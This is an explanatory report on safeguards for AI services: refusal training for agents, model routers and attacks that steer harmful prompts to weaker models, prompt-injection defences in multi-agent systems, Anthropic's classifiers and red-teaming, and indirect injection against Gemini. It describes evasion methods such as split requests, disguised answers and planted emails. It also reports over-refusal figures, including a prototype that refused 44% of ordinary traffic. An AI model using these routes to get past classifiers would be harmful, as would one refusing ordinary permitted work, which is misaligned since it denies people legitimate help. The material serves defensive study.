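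*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open-weight models handled the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. A safety reminder in the system prompt is easy to add and works well for some models. It reduced the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

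*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) provides the best evidence of improvement. The researchers tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful requests, with and without five frameworks for scientific work. They measured the attack success rate as the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three tries. For direct requests, the largest increase in this rate from any framework was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, and zero for GPT-6-Luna. In adaptive tests, however, all five frameworks made GPT-6-Luna less safe, though the effect was smaller than for GPT-5.5. The effect also varied by framework, and some combinations of model and framework were safer than the model alone.

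### Training agents to refuse

The comparison cannot show that refusal training on agent tasks caused the improvement, because the four models differ in more than their safety training. Lee and colleagues did not identify which parts of the frameworks caused the changes, and Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell which stage of training had created the gap in their models.

*AgentAlign* (2025) offers one method for such training. It turns abstract patterns of harmful activity into concrete instructions for an agent with simulated tools. It pairs these harmful instructions with refusals and harmless ones with completed tasks, so the model learns when to act and when to decline. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several successors, including one that uses reinforcement learning to train agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user to confirm sensitive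 actions.

Most of this work covers agents that call named tools. A call to a "send email" tool has an obvious meaning, as do its recipient and text. A browser agent's action may be just a click at some point on a page, and whether that click is harmful depends on what the page shows and what came before. Progress with named tools may therefore not carry over to the kind of agent Chiang and colleagues tested.

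Making an agent refuse more often can also make it refuse legitimate tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 14.8% of legitimate tasks, up from zero, after researchers added 20 examples of earlier refusals to its prompt, without further training. One of the Qwen models rose from zero to only 0.8%, so a large increase is not inevitable.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that in chat the harm is in the text, where a model can learn to recognise it, whereas an agent does harm by exceeding the authority its user granted, and the text does not contain that information. The paper concludes that refusal training makes agents less capable without making them secure. It instead proposes least privilege, in which software outside the model allows each agent only the access its task requires.

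Rules enforced outside the model help. When Cartagena and Teixeira turned on software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results, the share of runs that leaked such data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the improvement came from the rules.

But the argument about authority works best when an agent acts against its user's wishes. A user who asks for a phishing email has already given the agent the authority to send it, and a rule that lets the agent send email on the user's behalf will allow that email too. The service still has to judge the request itself, and if the main model does this unreliably inside a framework, a separate classifier has to do it.

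## Services that route requests between models or agents

Many services use several models because the best model is expensive and most requests don't need it. A router estimates how difficult or sensitive each request is. It might send an easy question to a cheap model, a hard one to a stronger model, and a sensitive one to a model with more careful safety training.

The most-studied routers choose between a strong model and a weak one. They estimate the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and send it the request only if that probability reaches a threshold. The operator can save money by raising the threshold, which sends more requests to the weak model. The rule does not account for which model is more likely to refuse a harmful request.

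### Robustness as a weighted average

Suppose a router sends a share *w* of harmful prompts to the weak model, and count every harmful answer as a failure. If the router's choices are unrelated to which prompts would fool which model, then

service's failure rate = w × weak model's failure rate + (1 − w) × strong model's failure rate.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured failure rates for an older pair of models. The test used 50 harmful questions, each asked on its own and with four kinds of jailbreak, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o, the strong model, failed on 10.4% of them, and the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B failed on 76%.

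If a router splits prompts evenly between GPT-4o and Mixtral, the formula gives a failure rate of 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues measured 42.8% for one router. An attacker then manipulated that router into sending 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, and the failure rate rose to 73.4%, close to the formula's 73.5%. Before any manipulation, all four routers in the study had failure rates between 40.4% and 45.2%, so none was much safer than choosing a model at random. An attacker with complete control of the router could send every prompt to Mixtral, and GPT-4o's safety training would make no difference.

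### Where harmful prompts go by default

Zhang and colleagues had set the thresholds to produce an even split. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) kept the default thresholds. Even without any attempt to manipulate the routers, two of the three open-source routers sent only 4% and 8% of harmful prompts to GPT-4o, and the third sent 48%. The rest went to Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful prompt in their tests. With the first router, the service would fail on at least 96% of harmful prompts, even if GPT-4o refused all the others.

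Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building AI services. One chose between two Llama models and sent 69.3% of harmful prompts to the stronger one. The other chose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and sent 10% of them to Sonnet. They did not report how often the weaker models complied with harmful prompts, so the 10% does not prove that the service was unsafe.

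The open-source routers seemed to route questions by topic more than by difficulty. They sent almost all coding and maths questions to GPT-4o, including simple ones that the weaker model could answer equally well. Kassem and colleagues suspect that this came from the training data, which consisted of judgements about which of two answers was better. If the judges preferred an answer to a refusal, such data could even teach a router that the weaker model does better on harmful requests.

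The study used only 50 harmful questions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact shares are a poor guide to current services. But any router that routes requests based only on answer quality and cost could have the same problem.

### Attacks on the router and a filter against them

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "control-plane integrity" for a service's ability to keep adversarial inputs from influencing which model gets a request. Zhang and colleagues list higher cost, lower quality and loss of safety as risks when a service lacks it.

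An attacker who intercepts honest users' requests can alter them so that the router sends easy questions to the strong model, which costs the operator money, or hard questions to the weak model, which gives users worse answers. The attacker can also be a user who wants a harmful request to reach the model least likely to refuse it. This last threat is the most realistic, because someone who can alter other people's traffic could probably do worse things than change which model answers.

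Raising the service's costs was the easiest attack. Attackers who could see the router's scores usually diverted more than 85% of the requests meant for the weak model to the strong one. Users would have had little reason to complain, because their answers improved: on maths problems, the service's score rose from between 33 and 38 to as much as 57.6 out of 100. Attacks on safety diverted over 90% of the prompts meant for the strong model to the weak one with one router, but less than half with the other three.

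Zhang and colleagues propose putting a filter in front of the router as a defence. They trained a small language model to tell whether two requests are of the same kind (both ordinary or both altered) or of different kinds. The filter compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if the model classifies most of the pairs as different. A version trained on single requests instead of pairs wrongly flagged more than 85% of the ordinary requests in two of the four test sets.

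The full filter was 99% to 100% accurate on test sets with equal numbers of ordinary and altered requests. Zhang and colleagues give its average false positive rate as below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. It would block about 4% of complex but unaltered questions, which look most like altered ones. The filter takes nine milliseconds per request.

Other defences did badly on the same tests. One existing safety filter flagged nearly every ordinary request, and another was no better than chance. A majority vote among four routers didn't help, because the same alterations worked against all of them.

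The near-perfect figures come from a static test that used the same three attack methods as the filter's training examples. In an adaptive test, attackers who could see only the router's and filter's scores never succeeded, but those who also knew in detail how the filter worked still rerouted 26% to 32% of requests. Both tests used ordinary questions and attempts to raise costs, so how well the filter prevents a loss of safety is unknown. The filter looks for altered requests, so it would not have helped with Kassem and colleagues' routers, which sent harmful prompts to the weak model even when nobody had altered them. An operator can fix that only by making every model safe enough or by routing on risk as well as difficulty.

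### OpenAI's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, their preferences, and measured correctness. Smaller versions of both models took over when a user reached a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics blamed the router for disappointing answers at launch.

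In the system card's tests of known jailbreaks, the fast model gave unsafe answers to prompts about non-violent crime 6.6% of the time, about 13 times the reasoning model's rate of 0.5%. By the formula above, splitting these prompts evenly between the two models would give a rate of about 3.6%, and no split could raise it above 6.6%. OpenAI had given both models safety training, and even this worst case was far better than with Mixtral, although the comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

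OpenAI soon used routing for safety as well. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. One reason OpenAI gave was that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial inputs better. Routing a person in distress is a similar problem to routing an attacker. Later in September, ChatGPT's head Nick Turley said that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

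By October, OpenAI (2025) was instead sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. It had also retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better, and a service has less need to reroute messages that its default model can handle. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company reported that automated graders found 91% of the new version's answers compliant with its guidelines, up from 77%, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

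OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These messages are rare, like adversarial emails, so even a good detector may flag more ordinary messages than real cases. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. False positives do less harm in a router than in a filter that blocks requests, because the user still gets an answer.

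Routing by difficulty has since become less automatic. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching users on its Free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In March 2026 it made automatic switching optional for paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). As of October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol as the default chat model for most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna as the default for Free and Go. An attacker with a free account can reach the free plan's default model without manipulating a router, so that model has to be robust enough without help from a stronger one.

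A service can also route suspicious requests to a weaker model for safety. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, was good enough at finding security flaws that OpenAI worried about misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, with a notice to the user. (Safety classifiers can be chained in a similar way, with a small one passing suspicious cases to a larger one.) For some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI instead added another automated check, which can delay the answer. Users may get the option to retry with a faster, less capable model, but OpenAI says the check will not switch models silently.

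### Messages between agents

A service can also divide one job among several agents, with an orchestrator that decides which agent does what. The agents pass text to each other, so an instruction planted in a document can affect agents that never opened it. A filter at the edge of the service doesn't check these internal messages.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied this in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. An orchestrator gave work to agents for retrieval, coding, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker could control content that at least one agent processed, but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy ran 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate of the three. An attempt succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role, even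 if no harm followed. When only instructions in the system prompts protected the agents, 31.2% of attempts succeeded.

They then added four system-level defences:

- Message signing gives each internal message a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Agents quarantine unsigned messages.
- Sanitisation checks whatever enters or leaves an agent. It enforces the expected format and a maximum length, and a classifier looks for instructions in what should be plain data.
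- Privilege scoping applies least privilege to each agent's role. The retrieval agent, for instance, cannot run code.
- Anomaly detection compares the messages with a map of who should be writing to whom, and flags unexpected recipients, volumes, content or sequences.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, by the route the attack took:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
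|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Privilege scoping | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences. Weighting the bottom row by the number of attack types gives an average of 3.2%, although the same calculation for the top row gives exactly their 31.2%. Some of the rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of successes. For example, four types of attack used messages between agents, for a total of 200 attempts, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4. Paul and Nandy explain neither discrepancy. The reduction is large either way, but there is little reason to trust the decimals.

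Message signing worked surprisingly well against both forged messages and legitimate agents that pass on bad instructions. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so signing should stop forgeries. It should do much less about the second problem, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction can still sign its own messages. The paper doesn't explain this result.

The comparison also favoured the four new defences, because Paul and Nandy refined failed attacks until they got past the system prompts but did not adapt them to the new defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

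The burden on honest users is also uncertain. The defences added about 5% to the running time. The sanitisation classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%, which would mean a nearly 30% chance of at least one false alarm over 15 independent messages. The study does not report how many honest users' jobs still finished correctly.

The two researchers tested their own defences on one system with models from 2024. Their results are decent evidence that each defence can block the route it was designed for, but weak evidence that another service would get down to 4%. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that studies of injection defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so their rates are not directly comparable.

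Other work supports checks inside the system but does not establish one standard design. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked a harmless marker through 950 agent runs with five models. The planted content reached every model, and safety differed only in what happened next, such as whether an agent passed the content on.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied how agents divided the work and communicated. The attacker was the user, and they tested no dedicated defences. With GPT-4o, using a central orchestrator was the riskiest of three layouts for browser tasks, where agents completed 31% of harmful requests, but the safest for coding, where they completed 17.5%. The choice of model mattered at least as much, and GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any layout. The researchers could not explain why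 the effects differed so much between settings, and they recommend testing each system separately.

Privilege scoping seems the most likely of Paul and Nandy's four defences to work elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. But when it was the only defence, 34% of the attacks delivered through tool outputs still succeeded, since a deceived agent can misuse the tools it is allowed to use.

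## Safety classifiers placed around Claude

Least privilege can stop an agent from misusing a tool, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful. A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without calling any tools. To prevent this, the service has to detect that either the request or the answer is dangerous.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore put separate classifiers around them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers had also tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but what it learned did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

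### An attacker who needs a lot of help

The attacker in Sharma and colleagues' threat model wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon but lacks the expertise to make one. They argue that a model significantly helps this person only if its answers meet three conditions. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. They must cover the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. And they must be detailed and specific, since general knowledge is available elsewhere.

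A jailbreak that works on one question meets none of these conditions well. The defence therefore targets universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject and effectively remove the model's safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at each step with fully detailed help, and 50% with about half the detail. Based on the best result in their red-teaming, they give an attacker facing the classifiers a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The average chance of success per step is then

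0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95^50, or about 8%, to 0.77^50, or about two in a million. The paper's simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000 times. Over five steps, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. The defence is therefore much stronger against someone who needs help with everything than against someone who is stuck on a few points.

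The paper presents this as an illustration, not an estimate. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a person who gets a bad answer can often notice and ask again.

### From a written list to two classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden part includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted part includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting, because these classifiers were meant only to block help with chemical weapons.

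The permitted part protects honest users, and training data based on it also improved robustness by more than 40%. A developer has to set a classifier's threshold high enough to let ordinary questions through. If the classifier gives similar scores to school chemistry and weapons chemistry, that threshold will also let many attacks through.

A language model without safety training then wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from contractors. They trained two language models as classifiers on this data. They can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new data.

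The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads only the answer. The input classifier also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier might not be able to read an answer written in that code.

### Judging an unfinished answer

The output classifier scores Claude's answer after every token because users see the text as the model writes it. Each score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. If the classifier waited for the complete text, it would either delay the answer or flag harmful text only after the user had read it.

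Nobody can take back text that a user has already seen, so a low score later in the answer can't make up for a high one earlier. The training reflects this by using

score at token *t* = highest score at any token from 1 to *t*.

This rule makes learning unstable at the start of training, because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin with each token's own score and gradually switch to the maximum.

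Token-by-token scoring was less accurate than having the classifier read the whole text and state its verdict as a word, but it was simpler to combine with live answers. Some harmful text can also appear before the service stops an answer. In a test with 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues took the answers that the output classifier had blocked and cut each one at the point where a live service would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks, the part that the user would have seen was already harmful.

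### The prototype that refused almost half of all requests

The best-known results in the 2025 paper come from two different versions of the system. Human red-teamers attacked the prototype, while the low figures for added refusals and compute come from a later version.

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it (the central estimate is 4,720) and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The test was adaptive because participants knew how the system was built and learned which of the answers they obtained had passed.

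None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Even these numbers may exaggerate the danger, because many of the strongest reports exploited grading that could reward long answers for including a lot of general technical material.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

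One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those attacks as blocked.

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's effect on a random sample of the participants' prompts. The attack success rate, here the share of prompts that got a harmful answer, was 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with it. Both rates are low because participants had often reworded their questions until little of the harmful meaning remained. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the other two layers, which is the miss rate to use when calculating how many attacks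 get past all the layers.

### The practical version and the public challenge

The later version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, and had a much longer list of permitted topics. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. Some of the prompts were types designed to get past classifiers, but the test was still static.

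The classifiers increased the estimated computing cost by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test. Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same level of robustness.

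In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude protected by these classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 chat messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

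The attackers had two advantages they would lack in real life. An automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers when it finds a weakness. But a real attacker could have more than a week. The challenge also confirmed that a 4.4% success rate in a static test does not rule out a universal jailbreak.

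### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. Further red-teaming had uncovered two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. One kind split up a request so that the input classifier received only harmless-looking pieces. The other had the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier sometimes could not interpret without the question.

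These attacks also tend to make the model less capable. On GPQA's hardest subset, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. This offers some protection when the attacker can't recognise a wrong answer. But the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks might reduce the model's abilities less, so Cunningham and colleagues did not rely on this protection.

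The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each new part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, less than half the rate.

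However, the counts are small, so the explanation for the improvement is more convincing than the statistics. If the two systems were equally robust and each query had the same chance of revealing a vulnerability, the new system would still appear at least this much better about a quarter of the time.

### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the questions. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by placing a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger one, which decides whether to block them.

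A false alarm in the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal. The small classifier can therefore have a low threshold and flag many harmless conversations, which makes up for its lower accuracy. It cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's cost for reading everything is 1, the cost of the two stages is

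1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier. Its robustness was about the same, with five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries.

None of those five worked on all eight questions. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this two-stage system, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the classifiers.

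### Probes of Claude's internal state

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost, since it had to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. These numbers, called activations, make up the model's internal state. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

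score at token *t* = W · (activations at token *t*) + *b*,

where W is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

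Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange but the probe has to judge every token. If two answers share the same harmless opening and only one later becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and react when the danger appears. This weighting also heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which makes sense when a single alarm can interrupt an answer.

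They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not get an entire answer flagged. In a static test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, almost as good as the large classifier's, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A probe also helps with correlated failures. The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the large classifier therefore worked better than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the best mix using the test data, which usually makes a result look better than it is, but a simple half-and-half mix did nearly as well.

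In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the large classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the large classifier.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
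| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest success is the reduction in compute. Anthropic puts the final system's compute use at roughly 1% of what running Claude takes. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, which compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase from 2025. That increase came from 19 conversations in a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the old system, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final rate comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers ran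 in the background.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is too few to rank this system above the other new ones. Across all three new systems, red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result at least this much better than the old system's would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the new approach is more robust. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions along the way, and the systems protected different Claude models.

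Cunningham and colleagues also report that software bugs had again created working jailbreaks during development. They recommend end-to-end testing for this reason.

### Advice from an open imitation

Outside researchers can't inspect Anthropic's classifiers, but they can build a similar pipeline from public models. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that attackers could defeat the layers of such a pipeline one after another.

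They list several reasons why the result may not carry over to a commercial service. Their models were probably much smaller, and they generated far less training data than Anthropic. They tested only English requests, mostly about weapons. For their main result, they also assumed that the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. The test favoured the defence in one respect, because they allowed a false positive rate of 15%, far more than a real service could tolerate.

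Given that assumption about the attacker, McKenzie and colleagues' most practical advice is that a service should give the same kind of refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request. They also recommend keeping the models that serve as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, and testing the complete pipeline against attacks designed for several layers. Uniform refusals make the service slightly harder for honest users, who can't tell whether to reword their question or give up.

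### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

By late 2026, the main difference between two Anthropic products was the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, likewise says the added safeguards stop Fable from doing certain tasks in fields where the same knowledge can help or harm.

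When a classifier flags a request, the service can switch to another model instead of ending the conversation. According to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, the service falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, even though Mythos 5 scores far higher. OpenAI used a similar fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex.

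The same system card implies a change in the threat model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers develop chemical or biological weapons. Such attackers may employ experts who can check the model's answers and need help with only a few difficult steps. The 2025 argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks assumed an attacker who could not check the answers and needed help with many steps, so it is less reassuring here. For well-resourced attackers, a jailbreak that works on a handful of questions might be enough.

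Anthropic has since had to both tighten and loosen the classifiers. After a jailbreak prompted US export controls, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

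In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards because they were blocking too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut blocks by about 85%, but that the safeguards still blocked virology and toxicology work that could also help an attacker. If Anthropic removed the right blocks, most of the biology requests that Fable 5 had been blocking were legitimate.

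## Gemini in Google Workspace

Gemini in Google Workspace can read a user's Gmail messages, Docs files and Calendar entries, including those from strangers. A stranger could send an email containing an instruction to forward the user's passport number. Anthropic's classifiers would do little to stop this attack because they detect dangerous subject matter.

Google has published two kinds of evidence about its defences. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tested the model on its own, outside the product, and reported success rates. The Workspace team has described the product's defences and how it tests them, without giving success rates.

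### An attacker who controls one item

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls one item that Gemini retrieves, such as an email or a calendar entry. The attacker doesn't know the user's private data or the conversation, and wants Gemini to make a specific tool call, such as one that sends them that data.

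They write the model's output as

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)).

M is the model, x_user is the user's request, d_priv is the private data, and x_adv is the attacker's text, which is the only part the attacker chooses. "Combine" joins x_user, d_priv, and x_adv into a single input for the model, and y is the model's output, including any tool calls.

An attack succeeds if the output contains the tool call that the attacker wanted. If c* stands for that call, with the private data filled in, the test is

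success = 1 if y contains c*, and 0 otherwise.

The attack success rate is the average of this score, which here means the share of test conversations in which Gemini makes the call.

The attacker has to write x_adv in advance, so the same text must work in many possible conversations. This is harder than writing for one known conversation, but the attacker can send a text that works to thousands of people unchanged. The report is inconsistent about whether the attacker knows the wording of the user's request. Knowing it would make the attack somewhat easier.

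This test measures one kind of harm. If the planted text makes Gemini write a false summary, or leak the data by some other route, the attack still counts as a failure.

The evaluation also covers only the model's output, because Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested Gemini without the product's guardrails. Workspace might still have removed the planted text before Gemini read it or asked the user for confirmation afterwards.

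### Eight added defences, tested twice

The researchers first tried to protect Gemini 2.0 by adding defences around it, without retraining it. They tested eight. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a summary of the work, lists six types and divides them into changes to the prompt and checks on what goes in or comes out:

| Defence | Kind | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
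| In-context learning | Change to the prompt | Examples in the prompt demonstrate how to ignore planted instructions |
| Spotlighting | Change to the prompt | Markings set retrieved text apart from the user's request |
| Paraphrasing | Change to the prompt | A model rewords the retrieved text, which may break a carefully worded attack |
| Classifier | Check | A separate model flags text that contains planted instructions |
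| Self-reflection | Check | The model reviews its own work for signs that an attack has misled it |
| Perplexity filter | Check | Software flags text that a language model finds very improbable |

These defences make different assumptions about the attacker. A perplexity filter, for example, calculates

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

Ordinary prose has low perplexity and a string of random characters has high perplexity, so a perplexity filter works only when adversarial text looks strange. Some automated attacks do, but a polite sentence asking for a message to go to a new address does not. Spotlighting depends on the model giving less authority to marked text, however it is worded, and the model has to learn to do this.

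Several defences looked good in the static test, and Google DeepMind says they reduced the attack success rate significantly.

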